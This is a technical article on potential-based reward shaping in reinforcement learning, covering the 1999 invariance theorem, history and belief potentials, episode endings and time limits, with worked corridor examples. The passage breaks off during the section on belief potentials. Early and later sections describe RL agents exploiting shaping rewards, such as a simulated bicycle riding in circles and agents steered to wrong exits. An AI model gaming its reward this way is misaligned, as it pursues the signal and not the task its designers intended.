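# Potential-based reward shaping under partial observability and function approximation

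## The guarantee and the assumptions behind it

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. The designer writes a function, called the potential, that roughly estimates how promising each situation is, and gives the agent an extra reward equal to the discounted change in potential at each step. The technique is well regarded because Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, under certain conditions, the extra reward does not change the best way of acting. An agent that sees the world through a camera or stores its estimates in a neural network usually violates at least one of those conditions, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which one.

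### Rewards, returns and values

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent chooses an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a reward R(s,a,s′). Under the Markov property, the probability of each next state depends only on s and a, so knowing earlier states and actions would not help predict it.

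A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and its Q-function, written Q\*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

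Q\*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q\*(s′,a′) ]

Here the maximum is over the next actions a′ and the expectation is over the next states s′. An agent that knows Q\* can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q\* value in each state.

Murphy (2025) illustrates these definitions in *Reinforcement Learning* with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end. The agent moves up or down. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and either exit ends the episode. If we number the cells 1 to 3 from the top and set γ to 0.9, moving down is worth 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. Moving up from cell 2 is worth 0.729, because the agent has to come back, and moving up from cell 1 is worth 0, because it ends the episode with no reward.

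### Why designers add rewards, and how agents exploit them

The reward in the corridor is sparse, so the agent gets no signal until it reaches the right exit. This hardly matters with three cells, but if the corridor had three thousand, an agent that begins with random moves could act for a very long time before it learned anything. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for apparent progress.

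The agent then maximises the total, including the part the designer meant only as a hint. In Murphy's example, a footballer rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had the same problem with a simulated bicycle. Their agent earned a bonus whenever it headed for the goal and paid no penalty for heading back, so it kept riding round its starting point in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius.

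Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a numerical example of the mistake. A bicycle moves along a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If every move towards the goal gets an extra 3, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. Each trip forward and back then gains 1, and enough such trips outweigh any reward for reaching the goal. Klassen fixes this by giving the successive positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move. A move forward still gives 2, but a move back now gives −4, so the round trip loses 2, the same as without the added reward.

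### The theorem

Ng and colleagues generalised this repair. Let φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add to the task's own reward the shaping reward

F(s,a,s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then optimal without it, and the reverse also holds. This property is policy invariance. The potential does not have to be accurate. A badly chosen one may be useless as a hint, but it does not move the optimum.

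The proof, as Klassen sets it out, takes the Bellman equation for the original task and subtracts φ(s) from both sides. Adding and subtracting γφ(s′) on the right then gives

Q\*(s,a) − φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′,a′) − φ(s′) ) ]

The two new terms cancel because φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′ and so passes through the maximum. What remains is the Bellman equation of the task with the shaping reward, with Q\* − φ in the place of the Q-function. Writing Q′ for the shaped Q-function, this gives

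Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − φ(s)

The shift depends on the state and not on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best. In the corridor, take potentials of 1, 2 and 3 for the cells and 0 for both exits:

| Cell | φ | Q\* down | Q\* up | Q′ down | Q′ up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.19 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −1.1 | −1.271 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.81 | −2 | −2.19 |

All the values have changed, and some have changed sign, but the gap between the two actions in each cell is what it was.

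The identity also holds for the Q-function of any fixed policy. This follows from summing the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory. Each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounting makes the two terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the shaped return after T steps as the original return plus γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the final-state term vanishes as T grows, leaving only the initial-state term, which is the same whatever the agent does.

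If φ equals the optimal value function V\*, the shaped optimal values are zero everywhere. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that the expected immediate shaped reward is then zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. This is more useful, because the agent can recognize a mistake without looking ahead. Designers don't have V\* before the task is solved, but they can try to approximate it. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates of V\* as the potentials in their experiments.

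The theorem also establishes that the potential form is necessary in the worst case. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces this part from the original. If no φ yields a given shaping reward, then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy optimal with the shaping is optimal without it. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, no potential can reproduce a bonus of 0.01 for each downward move, but moving down is still optimal with that bonus. If the bonus is 1 instead, shuttling between cells 3 and 2 forever is worth about 4.7 from cell 3, compared with 2 for leaving by the rewarded exit. A designer who knows the task well may be able to tell the safe bonus from the unsafe one, but potentials are safe without such knowledge.

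Knowing part of how the environment works, for example that a wall makes certain transitions impossible, mostly does not allow other kinds of shaping reward. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based rewards are still the only additive rewards that preserve the optimal policy in every environment compatible with that knowledge, as long as different actions could lead to the different successors of each state. Their proof is for discounted tasks that never end.

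### What the theorem assumes

The potential must be a function of the state, and the state must be Markov. The proof relies on this when it subtracts φ(s) from both sides. The potential and the Q-values are defined on the same state, so every action's Q-value in that state shifts by the same amount. If φ depended on something outside the state, such as what the agent saw ten steps earlier, one row of the Q-table could require several different shifts. The classical result also assumes a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the many methods that change the potential during training and the extra conditions they need.

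The task must either go on forever or end in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives no further reward. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) stresses that the 1999 proof covers only these cases. The condition matters in practice. If a designer gives every cell of the corridor, and both exits, the same potential of 10, the potential carries no information, but each step now gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If the program stops adding up rewards when the agent reaches an exit, leaving cell 1 by the unrewarded exit yields −1, while walking to the rewarded exit yields −1.9, so the agent learns to take the wrong exit. This happens because the shaping rewards leave behind the term γ^T φ(s_T), which is larger for shorter episodes.

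Setting the potential to zero at both exits removes the leftover term. The infinite-horizon theory also removes it, by treating an exit as a state that loops back to itself and applying the shaping reward there forever. Bahrpeyma credits the zero-potential rule for episodic tasks to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ, though Klassen's slides associate it with the 1999 identities for undiscounted tasks with an absorbing state.

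The last assumption is that the learner finds an optimal policy. The theorem compares the optimal policies of two MDPs and does not take into account the data, learning rate, computing budget or network architecture. Because the identity holds for every policy, a policy whose value is within some margin of the optimum in every state of the shaped task is within the same margin on the original task. But the theorem does not ensure that an algorithm that gets close to the optimum with the original reward will also do so with the shaped one.

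### Hidden states and approximate values

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state and instead receives observations that depend on it and may be noisy or incomplete. In a partially observable version of the corridor, a coin toss before each episode decides which exit gives a reward, and the agent sees its cell but not the coin. The hidden state consists of the agent's cell and the result of the toss.

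The agent can deal with this by keeping a belief, a probability distribution over hidden states given all its past actions and observations, and updating it at each step with Bayes' rule. In the modified corridor, the belief can be represented by one number, the probability that the bottom exit gives the reward. This number starts at one half. If a sign in cell 1 shows which exit gives the reward, the number changes to 0 or 1 when the agent reads it. A belief contains all the information from the history needed to act optimally, but as Murphy emphasises, computing exact beliefs and the best policy over them is intractable in all but small problems.

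Many agents therefore act on less information. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it cannot distinguish hidden states that produce the same observation, a problem called aliasing. Cell 2, for example, looks the same whichever exit is rewarded, so a memoryless policy has to treat the two cases alike even though they require opposite moves. Intermediate policies keep the last few observations or use a recurrent neural network, whose internal state can summarise a longer past.

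Function approximation departs from the theorem's setting even when the agent observes the full state. A table stores an independent value for each state-action pair. When there are too many states for a table, the agent instead represents values with a parameterized function, such as a linear model or a neural network. Adjusting a parameter to correct one state's value generally changes the values of other states, and the function may be unable to fit them all at once. Even in the corridor, no linear function of the cell number exactly fits the optimal values 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Most value-based methods also bootstrap, meaning they move an estimate towards a target that includes another estimate, typically the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. An error in one estimate can therefore spread to others.

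### Three questions in the word "invariance"

The claim that shaping does not change the policy is clear in a small MDP with exact values. Outside that setting, it can mean at least three things, and whether it is true depends on which one is meant.

One question, which doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, is whether the shaping reward changes how policies rank by expected return. Under the theorem's assumptions, shaping subtracts the same φ(s₀) from every policy's expected return from a given start state s₀, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the optimal policy. Other bonuses can preserve the optimal policy but change the ranking of the rest. With a bonus of 0.01 for each downward move, moving back and forth forever between cells 2 and 3 beats leaving by the worthless exit, although both earn nothing in the original task, and the best policy is still to go down. For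 potentials over observations or histories, whether the ranking is preserved depends on whether the shaping terms still cancel in the same way when summed.

Preserving the ranking does not guarantee that an algorithm will settle on the same policy. Tabular Q-learning, given suitable learning rates and enough visits to every state-action pair, converges to Q\* − φ and so makes the same choices as before. A linear model has to represent Q\* − φ with its features, which may be harder or easier than representing Q\*, depending on φ. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead maximises a truncated sum, in which the leftover term can differ between plans.

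Shaping is meant to change how the agent behaves during learning or planning. Ng and colleagues tested their potentials in a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the optimal value, and they compared it with half that potential and with no shaping. All three versions have the same optimal policies, so a lasting difference between the learning curves can only come from how the learner approaches the optimum. For a tabular learner, that difference amounts to a different choice of initial values.

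The theorem does not guarantee that the change is an improvement. Bahrpeyma also distinguishes safety, which the invariance results establish, from benefit, which has much less theory behind it. The difference between the route to a solution and the solution itself can matter more in planning than in learning, because a planner that has to act when its computing time runs out uses its current estimates, which include the potential from the first simulated step.

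## Returns when the potential depends on observations, hidden states or histories

A potential that depends on observations does not change which policy has the highest expected return, even though the 1999 proof relies on a Markov state and an observation is usually not one. The shaping rewards cancel when summed along a trajectory, whether the potential depends on a camera image, the hidden state of a simulator or the whole past. When the guarantee does fail, the cause is usually how episodes end or a mistake in how the program computes the shaping reward.

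### The sum along a trajectory

Let φ_t be the value of the potential at step t. The designer can compute it from anything at all, provided that the program uses the same number when the agent arrives at step t and when it leaves. The shaping reward for the move from step t to step t+1 is γφ_{t+1} − φ_t, and the return discounts it by γ^t. Over T steps the total is

(γφ_1 − φ_0) + (γ²φ_2 − γφ_1) + … + (γ^T φ_T − γ^{T−1} φ_{T−1}) = γ^T φ_T − φ_0

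The potentials between the first and the last cancel just as they do when the potential depends on states, and they would cancel even if they were arbitrary numbers. If the potentials along a trajectory are 2, 7, −1 and 4 and γ is 0.9, the three shaping rewards are 4.3, −7.9 and 4.6. Their discounted sum is 0.916, which equals 0.9³ × 4 − 2.

Jenner and colleagues compare this with a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the route. With discounting, the shaping total depends on the number of steps too. They also prove a converse for MDPs, that a shaping reward must come from a bounded potential if it has the same discounted total on all infinite trajectories from a given start state.

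Now average over everything random. If a policy π has expected return J(π) on the original task, its expected return on the shaped task is

J′(π) = J(π) + γ^T E[φ_T] − E[φ_0]

where the first expectation depends on the policy. As with state potentials, the middle term vanishes if the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. The last term is the same for every policy if the policy has no influence on how an episode starts. Under these conditions every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant, −E[φ_0].

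The condition on the limits is a little stronger than necessary. A potential that counts events can grow without limit, but if it grows by at most one per step, γ^T φ_T still goes to zero. The condition on the start usually holds too, because most training programs reset the environment. A robot that starts each episode where the previous one ended can violate this condition.

This argument doesn't use the Bellman equation or the Markov property, and it holds however the policy chooses its actions. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of policies within any class, such as all memoryless policies or all the policies that a particular neural network can represent. The best policy in a class is still the best in that class after shaping, even if the class does not contain the true optimum.

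The corridor with the coin toss gives a numerical example of this. The agent starts in cell 2 and can read the sign in cell 1. The potentials are again 1, 2 and 3 for the cells and 0 for both exits. This potential depends only on the cell number and is a poor hint, because it steers the agent towards the bottom exit even when the top one gives the reward.

| Policy | Original return | Shaped return |
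|---|---|---|
| Always move down | 0.4500 | −1.5500 |
| Best memoryless policy | 0.6268 | −1.3732 |
| Read the sign, then go to the exit that pays | 0.8145 | −1.1855 |

The best memoryless policy randomises in cell 2, moving up about 70% of the time. It follows the sign in cell 1 and moves down in cell 3. Shaping lowers all three returns by exactly 2, the potential of the starting cell.

For a policy with adjustable parameters, two objectives that differ by a constant have the same gradient, so an exact gradient method would follow the same path on both. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) shows that a state potential acts in the policy gradient as a baseline, which is a number the algorithm subtracts from its estimate of the return. A baseline changes how much the gradient estimates vary but not their average.

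### What the potential can depend on

The sum can start at any step, not only at the first. If h is the history up to step t, meaning all observations and actions so far, then under the same conditions

Q′(h,a) = Q(h,a) − E[φ_t | h]

The shift is the same for all actions because φ_t is fixed before the agent acts. Shaping therefore doesn't change the best action after any history for an agent that remembers its whole history.

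*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* proves a general version for episodic tasks, with potentials that may depend on arbitrary variables, including the agent's earlier training episodes. For an episode that ends at step N, the theorem requires that the expected value of γ^{N−t} φ_N − φ_t not depend on the action at step t. Both terms may depend on the action as long as the dependences cancel. The paper uses the theorem to convert curiosity bonuses into potential form. These bonuses reward the agent for novelty and often depend on much more than the current state. In two grid worlds, the converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

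When the potential depends on the current observation o, the history already contains o, so the shift is −φ(o). Hidden states that produce the same observation share a potential, which may make the shaping less useful but cannot change the ranking.

Canonaco and colleagues use observation potentials in their Atari experiments, although they do not call them that. The agent receives the console's memory as 128 numbers, but the potential for the game Venture depends on only four: the player's two coordinates, the room and a record of which rooms are locked. The potential is the optimal value of a simplified game without enemies in the main hall. Such a reduced description generally makes the process partially observable, and Canonaco and colleagues warn that an agent may perform poorly if it plans on the simplified game as if it were Markov. Using the simplified game's solution as a potential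 is much safer, because errors in the simplification can mislead the agent but do not change its objective.

In a simulator, the designer can compute the potential from the true state s, which the agent never sees. The shift in return, −φ(s), varies from episode to episode, but its average given the history h, −E[φ(s) | h], is the same for all actions.

In the corridor, suppose the potential is the optimal value for an agent that knows the result of the coin toss. In cell 3, this potential is 1 if the bottom exit pays and 0.81 if the top exit pays. For an agent that went straight from cell 2 to cell 3 without reading the sign, the two cases are equally likely, so the values of both its actions fall by 0.905, the average of the two potentials. For example, moving down has an original value of 0.5. Both exits have potential 0, so the shaped reward for moving down is 1 − 1 = 0 if the bottom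 exit pays and 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 if the top exit pays. The average is −0.405, which equals 0.5 − 0.905.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a second derivation, presented for ordinary MDPs, that also suits this case. He adds up the expected discounted number of visits to each state instead of following one trajectory. The visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from other states. Substituting this equation into the total shaping reward cancels every term except the negative of the starting states' average potential. The equation depends only on the environment's transitions, so it also holds when the agent cannot see its state.

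A privileged shaping reward can reveal the hidden state to recurrent policies that take their last reward as an input. In the example above, the move from cell 2 to cell 3 gives a shaping reward of 0 if the bottom exit is the rewarded one and −0.171 if the top exit is. A policy that receives this number can infer the coin toss without reading the sign, and it will then fail after deployment, when the simulator no longer supplies the number. The designer can avoid this by leaving the shaping reward out of the policy's input. A privileged potential can also cause errors in a value learner that stores one estimate per observation, even though the ranking of returns is unchanged.

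Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to use people's knowledge of the intermediate stages of a task, such as the doorways a robot should pass through. They report that the obvious potential, which is high at each doorway and zero elsewhere, did not work well. It rewards the agent for reaching a doorway but takes the reward back at the next step, which discourages the agent from continuing.

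Okudo and Yamada's alternative is φ(h) = η × c(h), where c(h) counts the subgoals reached so far in the prescribed order and η is a constant. The potential must depend on the history because the agent's position does not show which doorways it has already passed. With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, reaching the first subgoal gives 0.99, and each step after that gives −0.01 until the second subgoal, which gives 0.98. The agent therefore keeps most of what it has gained while it looks for the next subgoal. Okudo and Yamada collected subgoals for two navigation tasks from ten non-experts, and also tested a task in which a robot arm picks up objects. Their method learned faster than the baseline algorithm, random subgoals and the naive potential.

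The proof sums the shaped rewards over an infinite trajectory, where the intermediate potential terms cancel, and obtains Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − φ(h). The left side is written as a function of s and a alone, but the right side also depends on h. The agent can be in the same position s after reaching one subgoal or two, and the shift φ(h) differs between these cases. This does not change the ranking of policies by return, but a Q-table with one row per position has to store both cases in the same row.

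**An observation and an automaton state.** One way to avoid this problem is to give the agent the counter as an extra input. A reward machine, which does this more generally, is a finite automaton that changes state when certain events occur, keeping a short record of the part of the past that matters for rewards. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, use machines whose events depend on observations. They call a machine perfect if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does.

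With a perfect machine, the pair of observation and machine state is Markov, so a potential over such pairs is an ordinary state potential and the original theorem applies in full, including to Q-values. In the corridor, three machine states are enough: sign not read, reward at the top exit, and reward at the bottom exit. If the machine leaves out something relevant, the pair is still a function of the history, so shaping still preserves the ranking of returns, but the same guarantee no longer holds for the Q-values of the pairs.

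If the potential depends on the agent's next action, the first term of the sum becomes φ(s_0,a_0), which now depends on the policy because the policy chooses a_0. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the shaped value of an action is then Q(s,a) − φ(s,a), so the agent has to add φ(s,a) back before it compares actions.

If it doesn't, the advice has the opposite effect. In cell 2 of the original corridor, where the bottom exit always gives a reward, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up 0.729. If a designer recommends moving down by giving it a potential of 1, the shaped values are −0.1 for down and 0.729 for up, so a greedy agent moves up. Harutyunyan and colleagues later proposed potentials that depend on the action and the time, but *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* reports that Behboudian and colleagues proved this method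 does not always preserve the optimal policy.

### Discount mismatch and other failures to cancel

The cancellation is exact only if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the return. Suppose the program uses γ_F in the shaping reward while the learner maximises a return with γ. Besides the two boundary terms, the sum now contains

γ^t (γ_F − γ) φ_{t+1}

for every step t. If γ_F is larger than γ, this is a permanent reward for being in places with a high positive potential.

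The most common mistake is to use the plain difference φ(next) − φ(current), which is correct only without discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent starts at a potential of 0, next to a spot where it can stay forever at a potential of 5. With the plain difference, it gets 5 for moving there and nothing afterwards. With the correct formula, γφ(next) − φ(current), it gets 4.5 for the move and loses 0.5 at every later step, and the discounted losses exactly cancel the 4.5. If the task's real reward is 1 for leaving through an exit, the agent with the wrong formula never leaves. Grześ points out that a designer could make such a difference harmless only by fitting it to the transition probabilities of a specific environment.

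Many deep learning programs clip each reward to the range from −1 to 1, which can do similar damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, a round trip from potential 0 to potential 5 and back gives shaping rewards of 4.5 and −5, which cancel after discounting. Clipping changes them to 1 and −1, so the round trip earns a discounted total of 0.1. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation and replay buffers, which store old transitions for reuse, among the parts of deep learning systems where the guarantees need separate checking. A replay buffer can cause trouble when the potential changes during training, because the potential added when the agent enters a state may come from an older version than the potential subtracted when it leaves.

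Designers sometimes break the cancellation on purpose. In the Atari game Q\*Bert, Canonaco and colleagues set the shaping reward to zero whenever the player stands still, because the usual formula gives a small penalty for waiting, which encourages constant movement. They also raised a shaping reward of exactly 0 to 0.1. They acknowledge that these changes depart from the theory and may introduce bias. The shaped agent nevertheless matched a convolutional network, which learns from the screen image, after about a quarter as many interactions with the game. This is good evidence that the hints were useful, but a high score does not show that the best policy stayed the same.

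### Episodes that end at a non-zero potential

Even when all the middle terms cancel, a finite episode leaves the term γ^T φ_T. The policy has some control over this term because it influences where and when the episode ends.

An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 starts at potential 0, one step from two exits. The first exit gives a reward of 1 and has potential 0, while the second gives no reward and has potential 5. The shaped return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 for the first exit and 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the second, so the worse exit scores higher. Any potential above about 1.11 at the second exit would reverse the order.

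Grześ gives an example of the same form. One exit has reward 100 and potential 10, and the other has reward 0 and potential 1000. The agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. He also shows that the problem occurs in multiplayer games. In a two-player coordination game with outcomes worth 10, −10 and 9, a large potential on the −10 outcome creates a new equilibrium in which both players choose it.

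He had earlier recommended leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but the 2017 paper explains why this fails. The sum then stops one step earlier and leaves the term γ^{T−1} φ_{T−1}, so the potential of the second-to-last state distorts the choice instead. The correct fix is to keep the final shaping reward but set φ_T to zero. The last step then gives −φ_{T−1}, which cancels the potential the agent had accumulated. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another trajectory.

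Some very simple changes to the reward also require a potential of zero at terminal states. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). The constant potential of 10 that led the corridor agent to the wrong exit is an example. They found that earlier work on constant reward shifts had overlooked this requirement.

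Partial observability makes it more likely that the potential is non-zero when an episode ends. The agent spends part of the episode gathering information, so a designer may well want a potential that rises as the agent becomes more certain. Such a potential tends to be highest at the end. In the corridor with the sign, let the potential be 0 before the agent reads the sign and 10 afterwards. Reading the sign and taking the correct exit has a shaped return of 8.145. The agent instead learns to read the sign and take the top exit whatever the sign shows, which has a shaped return of 8.55 because the episode ends sooner and the leftover term is larger.

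The last observation may also be identical to an earlier one. If the potential depends only on the camera image, it can't be zero on the last image without also being zero on every identical earlier image. The training program knows when the episode has ended, so it can set the potential to zero at that point. The potential then depends on the observation and an end-of-episode flag, and the terms in the sum still cancel.

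### Time limits

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. For finite episodes, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires zero potential in all terminal states. Grześ's broader rule covers every state at which a trajectory stops, including states that are terminal only because time ran out.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and the value after termination is zero, whereas truncation depends on elapsed time. If a car race terminates after a certain number of laps, the driver should optimise for exactly that number. If the race is truncated instead, the driver should act as if it were to continue, and look after the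 car.

If the time limit belongs to the task, the remaining time is part of the state, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues. An agent that can't see the remaining time then faces a partially observable problem, even if it sees everything else. The paper gives the example of an agent that always heads for the closest goal, even when it no longer has time to get there.

A leftover term does more harm to an agent of this kind. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps with γ = 0.9. The agent starts at a desk that gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays. One step away is a lookout that gives no reward but has a potential of 20. Staying at the desk throughout gives a return of 6.51. An agent that can observe the time step stays for nine steps and moves to the lookout on the last one, so it loses only 0.39 of real return and gets a large shaping bonus. A deterministic memoryless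 agent that can't observe the time step must either always stay or leave at once. Staying has a shaped return of 6.51 and leaving has one of 6.97, so it leaves and gets no real reward. Randomising between staying and leaving reduces the loss but doesn't remove it.

Setting the final potential to zero restores the ranking in this example for both agents. For the agent without a clock, however, the same move unpredictably gives either the usual shaping reward or −φ_{T−1}. This averages out correctly over a whole episode, but it adds noise to everything the agent estimates during the episode.

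The situation is different if the designer uses the time limit only for convenience and wants a policy for a task that continues. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends that a learner that bootstraps should also do so at a time-out, which means adding the estimated value of the last state to its target. In that case the potential should keep its ordinary value. If V is the true value of the last state s_T, the learner's shaped value for it is V(s_T) − φ_T, and the target is

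r + γφ_T − φ_{T−1} + γ(V(s_T) − φ_T) = r + γV(s_T) − φ_{T−1}

The two terms with φ_T cancel, leaving the correct target for the previous state. If the program sets φ_T to zero in the shaping reward but still bootstraps from the shaped value, the target is too low by γφ_T, which is 4.5 when γ = 0.9 and φ_T = 5. Müller and Kudenko recommend zero potentials at both truncation and termination. At truncation, this is correct only if the learner treats the cut-off as an end with zero value instead of bootstrapping there.

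### How much a finite horizon matters

Canonaco and colleagues ask when a designer can leave the final potential as it is. They first prove that, in tasks where the only reward comes from reaching a goal, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the horizon of H steps.

If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and takes k steps, the return is γ^{k−1} and the leftover term is γ^k φ(goal). The leftover term is γφ(goal) times the return, so shaping multiplies the return by 1 + γφ(goal) and subtracts the initial potential. Faster routes remain better as long as the multiplier is positive. The theorem's proof also assumes that the potential is highest at the goal, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. Without this condition, an agent might do better by waiting somewhere else until time runs out.

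The restriction to policies that reach the goal in time is more serious in a POMDP, where it may be impossible to guarantee success. This example uses γ = 0.98 and the 70-step limit from their grid-world experiment, and sets the potential to 1 at the goal. Policy A reaches the goal in ten steps half the time and otherwise ends far away at potential 0. Policy B reaches it in ten steps 45% of the time and otherwise waits beside the goal at potential 0.98. The original returns are 0.42 for A and 0.38 for B. Adding the leftover term and ignoring the initial potential gives 0.83 for A and 0.87 for B, so the less reliable policy has the higher return.

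For general tasks they derive a horizon that is long enough. Let rewards lie between 0 and R and potentials between 0 and Φ, and let Δ be the smallest difference in expected return between any two policies that are not equally good. The shaped task with horizon H orders the policies as the original infinite task does if

H > log_γ ( Δ / (Φ + R/(1−γ)) )

If only the optimal policy must be preserved, Δ can be the gap between the best and second-best policies. The proof compares only expected returns, so it also holds for POMDPs and restricted policy classes.

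With Δ = 0.1, R = 1 and Φ = 5, the bound requires a horizon of 48 steps when γ = 0.9 and 693 when γ = 0.99. The size of the potential matters much less, because the bound depends on it logarithmically: raising Φ from 5 to 50 in the second case adds only about 35 steps. Canonaco and colleagues call the condition for the full order very restrictive. For randomised policies, no finite horizon satisfies the bound, because such policies can differ by arbitrarily little, which makes Δ zero. The bound is most useful for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic memoryless ones, but even then the designer has to know Δ.

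In 2023, Cipollone and colleagues proposed training two learners instead. One uses the shaped reward, and the other learns the original task off-policy, meaning from experience generated by a different policy. The final policy comes from the second learner, so the leftover term can't bias it, but the computation doubles. In a grid world with eight rooms, Canonaco and colleagues found that ordinary shaped Q-learning did better than this scheme. They explain this by their theorem for goal tasks, which implies that there was no bias to remove. For tasks with other kinds of reward, they still consider the two-learner scheme a sound choice when the extra computation is available.

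Setting the final potential to zero takes almost no computation and is exact for any horizon, which makes it the better default when the return really stops at the cut-off. However, it can make a learner avoid the goal at first. If the cell before the goal has a potential of 5 and the goal's reward is 1, the step into the goal gives −4. The total is still right because the agent received the potential in advance, but the agent may not have learned this yet. Müller and Kudenko calculate that the step looks attractive from the beginning only if the potential before the goal is smaller than the goal's reward minus (1 − γ) times the initial Q-value.

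Grześ identifies R-max as a case in which zero potentials would make shaping pointless. This algorithm learns a model of the environment and explores by assuming that any action it hasn't tried enough leads to an imaginary state with the highest possible value. When it plans, each simulated trajectory stops at the first unknown state. If that state has zero potential, R-max makes the same plans as it would without shaping, so even a very informative potential has no effect on what it explores. Grześ therefore lets unknown states have any non-negative potential and requires zero potential only at the known terminal states of the real task. The leftover term then directs exploration towards the more promising unknown states, much as it can help a planner that must stop at a fixed depth.

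## Potentials over beliefs

A belief depends only on the agent's past actions and observations, so a potential over beliefs is a kind of history potential. Shaping with it therefore preserves the ranking of policies, for the reasons given above. An exact belief is also a Markov state, which a camera image or a count of subgoals usually is not. The 1999 theorem therefore applies to exact beliefs in full, including the Bellman equation that planners use to compute values.

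### Why the theorem applies

Suppose the agent holds the belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hidden state s′:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′,a) Σ_s Pr(s′ | s,a) b(s) / Pr(o | b,a)

The sum predicts where the action leads, the factor in front of it favours states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to anything earlier than b. The probability of each observation, and so of each next belief, also depends only on b and a, as does the expected reward Σ_s b(s)R(s,a). A POMDP with exact beliefs is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. It has infinitely many states, but with discounting and a bounded potential the proof doesn't need a finite number. The shaping reward is γφ(b′) − φ(b), and

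Q′(b,a) = Q(b,a) − φ(b)

Suppose the sign in cell 1 of the corridor is right only 80% of the time. The agent can see its cell, so the belief is again a single number b, the probability that the bottom exit gives the reward. The agent starts in cell 2 with b = 0.5, moves to cell 1 and sees the sign pointing down. The new belief is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

Let the potential be 1 minus the entropy of the belief in bits. Entropy measures uncertainty, so this potential is 0 at b = 0.5 and 1 when the agent is sure. At b = 0.8 it is 0.278, and with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.278 − 0 = 0.250. If the agent can wait for a second, independent reading and it also points down, b rises to 0.941 and the agent gets another 0.331. If the second reading points up, b returns to 0.5 and the agent loses 0.278.

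### What a belief potential can measure

In 2013 Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, brought shaping to online POMDP planning, in which the agent plans between actions, and distinguished several kinds of belief potential. The simplest is the expected potential of the hidden state:

φ(b) = Σ_s b(s) φ(s)

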